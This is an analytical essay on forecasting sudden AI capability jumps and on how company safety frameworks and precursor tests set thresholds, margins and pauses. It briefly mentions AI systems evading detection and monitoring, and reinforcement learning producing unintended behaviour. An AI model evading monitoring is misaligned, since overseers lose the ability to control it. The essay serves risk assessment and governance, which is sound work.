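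Another assumption is that the releases are independent. Companies often build several models on the same base and copy one another's methods. If the 12 releases form four groups of three, and the models in each group either all jump or all don't, the forecaster has four trials instead of 12, and the bound rises to 53%.

A third assumption is that the next release resembles the previous ones. If the company trains it with a hundred times the compute, the bound may not apply, just as 200 failures by models below a task's minimum capacity are not evidence that the next larger model will fail.

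Correlation also distorts estimates from models that break harm into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models treat their parameters as independent. But an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent and 50% of the time when the same ability decides all five. A capability jump could raise the chances of several steps at once, so the independence assumption is especially unreliable for estimating the hazard of a jump.

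Forecasters can partly make up for a short record by using expert opinion as the prior. If experts expected one jump in ten releases, and the forecaster gave their view the weight of ten releases, the estimated chance of a six-month jump in the next four would fall from 51% to 39%. The forecaster should disclose that almost half of the evidence in this estimate is opinion.

### A rate that changes

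The most serious objection is that the rate of AI progress isn't constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a change in the trend of its combined capability scale in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year, a factor of 1.95.

A better choice of exposure might remove some of these changes, but not always. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, also found a break in its trend at GPT-5.2. The break remained when the paper plotted results against general capability instead of release date. A search for the most striking break can pick out a chance fluctuation, so the paper ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no real break. It found an apparent break this strong in only 0.3% of them.

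Estimates that assume a constant rate can fail badly, as mathematics shows. At the 1992–2025 rate, the chance that five or more of the 100 most-discussed open problems would be resolved in six months was about 1 in 9,000, but 32 were resolved in the second half of 2026.

A forecaster can use only recent data, so that the estimate responds faster to changes in the rate of jumps, but this leaves fewer jumps to estimate the rate from. If both jumps in the worked example came in the last six releases, dropping the first six raises the chance of a jump in the next four from 51% to 72%. Dropping them would be a mistake if the timing was luck. Even with a constant rate, both jumps would fall in the last four releases 9% of the time.

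In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how long an observer would have to watch AI improvements arrive to tell whether their rate is constant or rising, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In their model, AI helps to improve itself, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner, until capability becomes infinite and the model breaks down.

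| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The months come from an illustrative calibration and aren't a forecast. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone counting capability jumps, because when progress comes in a few large steps, the observer needs to see fewer of them, but the process is almost over by the time they have seen enough. Li and colleagues also give the observer unrealistic advantages, including knowing the starting rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next.

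AI progress also involves feedback loops. A company may slow down after a worrying estimate, and the systems it builds help develop their successors. Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks, which represent causes as one-way links, can't include such loops without extensions. Most experts at their workshop agreed that modellers should update when something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger model, instead of waiting for a fixed date. Forecasters can also make their estimates conditional, for example by giving one rate if a company uses AI for most of its research and another if it doesn't.

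### Jumps of a new kind

A count of past jumps includes only the kinds that someone thought to measure. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes much of the progress since late 2024 to reasoning models, and argues that forecasts now depend on whether one expects another breakthrough of that size. Its guess in February was that progress would soon level off, but that did not happen during the rest of the year.

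Suppose reasoning was the only such breakthrough in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. The formula used earlier then gives a rough estimate of a 28% chance of another in the next year. Counting from GPT-3's release in mid-2020 lowers that to 19%. With only one event, the estimate depends heavily on the start date.

No one can measure the rate of a kind of jump that no one has thought of. Jackson and colleagues conclude that risk models that cover only some scenarios may effectively give lower bounds on the total risk. Such a model may still be good enough for choosing between two safeguards, but a regulator can't use it to show that a system is safe. Forecasters could at least count surprises by listing, before each release, the abilities they expect and then recording how often the largest gain is in one they didn't list.

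### How to prove an estimate wrong

Nobody can test a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases, and waiting for the catastrophe would defeat the purpose of forecasting it. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead, for instance by comparing its assumptions with the results of trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Forecasts of capability jumps are easier to test because smaller jumps happen, and most of them harm no one.

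To make an estimate testable, a forecaster has to state the index, the size of jump, the exposure and the rate before the next release. If the forecaster in the example published a fixed rate of 0.21 per release, 15 releases in a row without a jump would count strongly against it, since that would happen only 4% of the time if the rate were correct. Six or more jumps in the next 12 releases would also count strongly against it.

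If the forecaster published the full range of plausible rates, the same test would take 28 releases without a jump, or seven years at four releases a year. The wider estimate reflects the forecaster's uncertainty more accurately, but it is much harder to prove wrong, and the process would probably have changed before the test was over.

Forecasters can get results sooner by including smaller jumps. The example's curve implies about 5.5 jumps of three months or more in the next 12 releases, which is enough to check that count and start testing a size law. They could also apply the same rules to many companies and benchmarks, as long as they count a method that spreads from one company to another as a single event.

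The test would be more informative if it compared forecasts that measure exposure differently, such as by releases and by compute. In a year with eight releases and little growth in compute, forecasters who count releases would expect more jumps than those who count compute. One such year would be weak evidence, but several could show which measure predicts jumps better.

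## Acting on precursor tests and on probabilities

Once a forecaster has published a probability, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Weather forecasters use the cost–loss rule, which compares the price of a precaution with the damage it would prevent. If an event has probability p, a protective step that costs C and averts a loss L is worth taking when

pL > C, or p > C / L

Only the loss that the step itself prevents counts towards L.

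The next model from the company with 12 releases has an 18% chance of a six-month jump. Suppose such a jump would cause $500 million of harm if the company did nothing. Extra monitoring of how customers use the model would avert $100 million of that, and pausing for several months to build stronger safeguards would avert the other $400 million.

| Step | Cost | Loss averted | Worth taking above |
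|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $2 million | $100 million | 2% |
| Pause | $200 million | $400 million | 50% |

Monitoring is easily worth it at an 18% chance of a jump. It is still worth it at 5%, the chance that remains when a good precursor test is negative, and at 3%, the low end of the 95% range for one release. So the company doesn't need a precursor to decide whether to monitor, just as engineers follow building codes without knowing when the next earthquake will come.

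The pause isn't worth it at 18%, or even at 41%, the high end of the range. An alarm with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would raise the chance to 64% and justify it. But the pause pays only if the alarm is reliable:

| Policy | Average cost per release, including harm not averted |
|---|---|
| Never pause | $72 million |
| Pause after an alarm (false-alarm rate 10%) | $60 million |
| Pause after an alarm (false-alarm rate 26%) | $86 million |
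| Always pause | $200 million |

The company would do better to ignore the alarm if the false-alarm rate is above about 18%. Howe's hardest test could not rule out a rate of 26%.

A low probability can justify a pause if the possible loss is large enough. If a pause costs $10 billion and would avert a trillion-dollar catastrophe, it is worthwhile when the chance of that catastrophe is above 1%. But nobody can measure that chance, and one company's pause may not avert the catastrophe if competitors carry on. If the pause prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%.

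### Thresholds and margins in company frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards take time to build, so a framework also needs a safety margin between the point where tests give a warning and the threshold.

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, set this margin at a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Its tests were supposed to give a warning at least that far before a model reached a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level.

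Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its techniques couldn't produce "confident buffer predictions". It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

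Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. But it says Anthropic "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", because a lone pause could leave less careful companies in front. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong safety argument, or if its safeguards are weaker than those of competitors who can all make one. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when a model poses significantly greater risks.

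The threshold for AI research can be met by a forecast, because it applies if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" twice the earlier rate of progress and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a filing of 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document on its newest model, dated the day before, that model itself probably hadn't met the threshold. Once the threshold is met, the policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but it doesn't automatically require a pause.

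OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a level. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. The cost–loss rule supports acting without such evidence when safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm.

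Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to a formal early-warning system. Its tests have alert thresholds meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the thresholds.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to divide each major risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, so they don't have to predict a specific date, but they must explain their assumptions. They don't have to identify a precursor either. Their safety margins must allow for improvements after testing and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Developers send their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office,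 so outsiders may not be able to check how well calibrated the forecasts are.

### What the tests assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that frameworks like these rely on the assumptions that every dangerous ability has a measurable precursor and that testers will detect it before the ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI.

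A programme of precursor tests can fail in at least two ways. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that a model passes one test and has the dangerous ability by the next. Or both abilities may appear together because a third factor, such as a new training method or a better way of using an existing model, produces them both. In the second case, no testing schedule would give a warning.

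The best reply to the first problem is to test often and leave a wide margin. Anthropic's policy gives an illustrative pace of progress, a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, or 81-fold if progress doubles. Suppose that a precursor appears a sixfold increase before the dangerous ability, and that it appears just after a test, which is the worst case:

| Effective compute between tests | Increase left after detection | Warning at ninefold a year | Warning at 81-fold a year |
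|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Threefold | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourfold | 1.5-fold | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Sixfold | None | None | None |

Testing on a calendar schedule is less safe when progress speeds up. At the faster pace, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, so a model could cross the whole margin after one test and before the next.

Frequent testing can also make each test less thorough. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because teams were rushing the tests instead of improving them. Anthropic says some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Suppose a rushed test finds a precursor 60% of the time and a thorough one 90%. Two rushed tests would find it 84% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 60% if both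 left out the same technique.

Developers can get earlier warning of a jump by finetuning the models they test. Snell and colleagues could sometimes forecast a jump by finetuning models trained with a quarter of the compute of the model that made it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that finetuning can help when people can supply training examples, but point out that nobody can supply them for attacks that haven't been invented yet.

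This reply makes a sudden jump less likely, but it doesn't solve the problem of abilities that appear together. To prepare for those, a developer would have to add safeguards well before any specific sign of danger and accept that many will turn out to be unnecessary.

Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental to tests based on a model's behaviour. They may be right, but the work on induction heads shows that measurements inside a network can reveal a necessary precursor to an ability. So far, researchers have shown this for only a few simple abilities.

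When the warning arrives also matters. If the danger is criminal misuse, a company can test a model after training and keep it private. But if the model itself might cause harm, training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that tests can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that waiting for the tests may be unsafe.

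### A shared limit on loss

In the essay that included OpenAI's loss curve, Pachocki proposed a limit that developers could apply without knowing which ability is coming. They would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable. The essay doesn't propose a number for the limit.

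This would treat falling loss as a weak precursor. A developer can't use it to predict what will happen at 0.70, but can measure it during training and stop in time. In a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Another METR employee preferred a perplexity limit to one on compute alone, because better methods let developers get more from the same compute.

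The most immediate objection is that companies' losses aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 nats:

| Developer | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | 0.80 |
| B | 1,450 | 0.69 |

With a limit of 0.70, developer B would have to stop and developer A could continue. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models the same score.

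Differences in data are harder to correct. A company whose training data resembled OpenAI's test code would get a lower loss without having a better model overall. Huxiu calls a truly comparable measure an unsolved technical problem. An independent body could keep a varied set of new texts secret and test every company's models on it, but the companies would have to give it access to their unreleased models.

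Even if loss were perfectly comparable between models, it would not reflect gains from later training, so a limit on loss could stop the less capable model first. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's reply to the proposal. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

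Kaplan also thinks a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate cheating would be easy, but thinks most other measures are easier to game.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks on which models practise. It has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggests also tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

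A limit could even cause a jump. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warns that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. When it ended, a company could apply them all at once, as OpenAI may have done with its backlog of pretraining research in 2026. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or delay the deployment of new models.

These objections are strong reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements. A combined rule could require extra checks when either the loss or the finished model's score on a test reaches an agreed level. It would miss fewer jumps than a limit on loss alone but raise more false alarms.

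### False alarms, clean tests and vague probabilities

Even a good alarm will sometimes cause an expensive, unnecessary pause. In the company's case, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, 36% of alarms are false, so there is a 74% chance that at least one of the first three is false. A company that gives up on the alarm after one mistake will lose its benefits, even though the alarm has worked as well as expected. A pause can also keep the company from learning whether an alarm was right, because if training stops, nobody finds out whether the ability would have appeared.

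A clean test result can be more dangerous than a false alarm if it leads a company to remove safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart give a cybersecurity example in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of one type of software flaw on a benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If weak testing like this meant the company's alarm caught 40% of jumps instead of 80%, the chance of a jump after a clean result would be 13% instead of 5%. The company should therefore keep monitoring after a clean test.

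Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". A clean result for today's model may therefore be weak evidence about a larger one.

Vague probabilities cause trouble only when the cost–loss threshold falls inside the range of uncertainty. Suppose the company is considering a third step that costs $60 million and averts $300 million of harm, so the threshold is 20%. The best estimate of 18% is just below the threshold, but the range runs from 3% to 41%. Taking the step wastes $51 million on average if the true chance is 3%, and not taking it costs $63 million on average if the true chance is 41%. People on both sides can cite a reasonable number, and the easiest outcome is to do nothing.

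Even the factor-of-ten probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use are precise enough for some decisions. An estimate of 1% to 10% is enough to justify a precaution that is worth taking above 0.5%, and to reject one that is worth taking only above 50%. If the threshold is 5%, it falls inside the band, so the company would need better evidence or a less burdensome precaution.

Companies can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance what they will do at each test result or probability, as Japan does with its earthquake advisories. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to set cautious red lines and, if a test result crosses one, to stop until they can make a stronger case for safety. They expect people under commercial and political pressure to explain such results away, especially since the science of testing is young enough to give them an excuse.

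Anthropic stopped relying on predefined tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or give a warning too early. The alternative has also been difficult. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".
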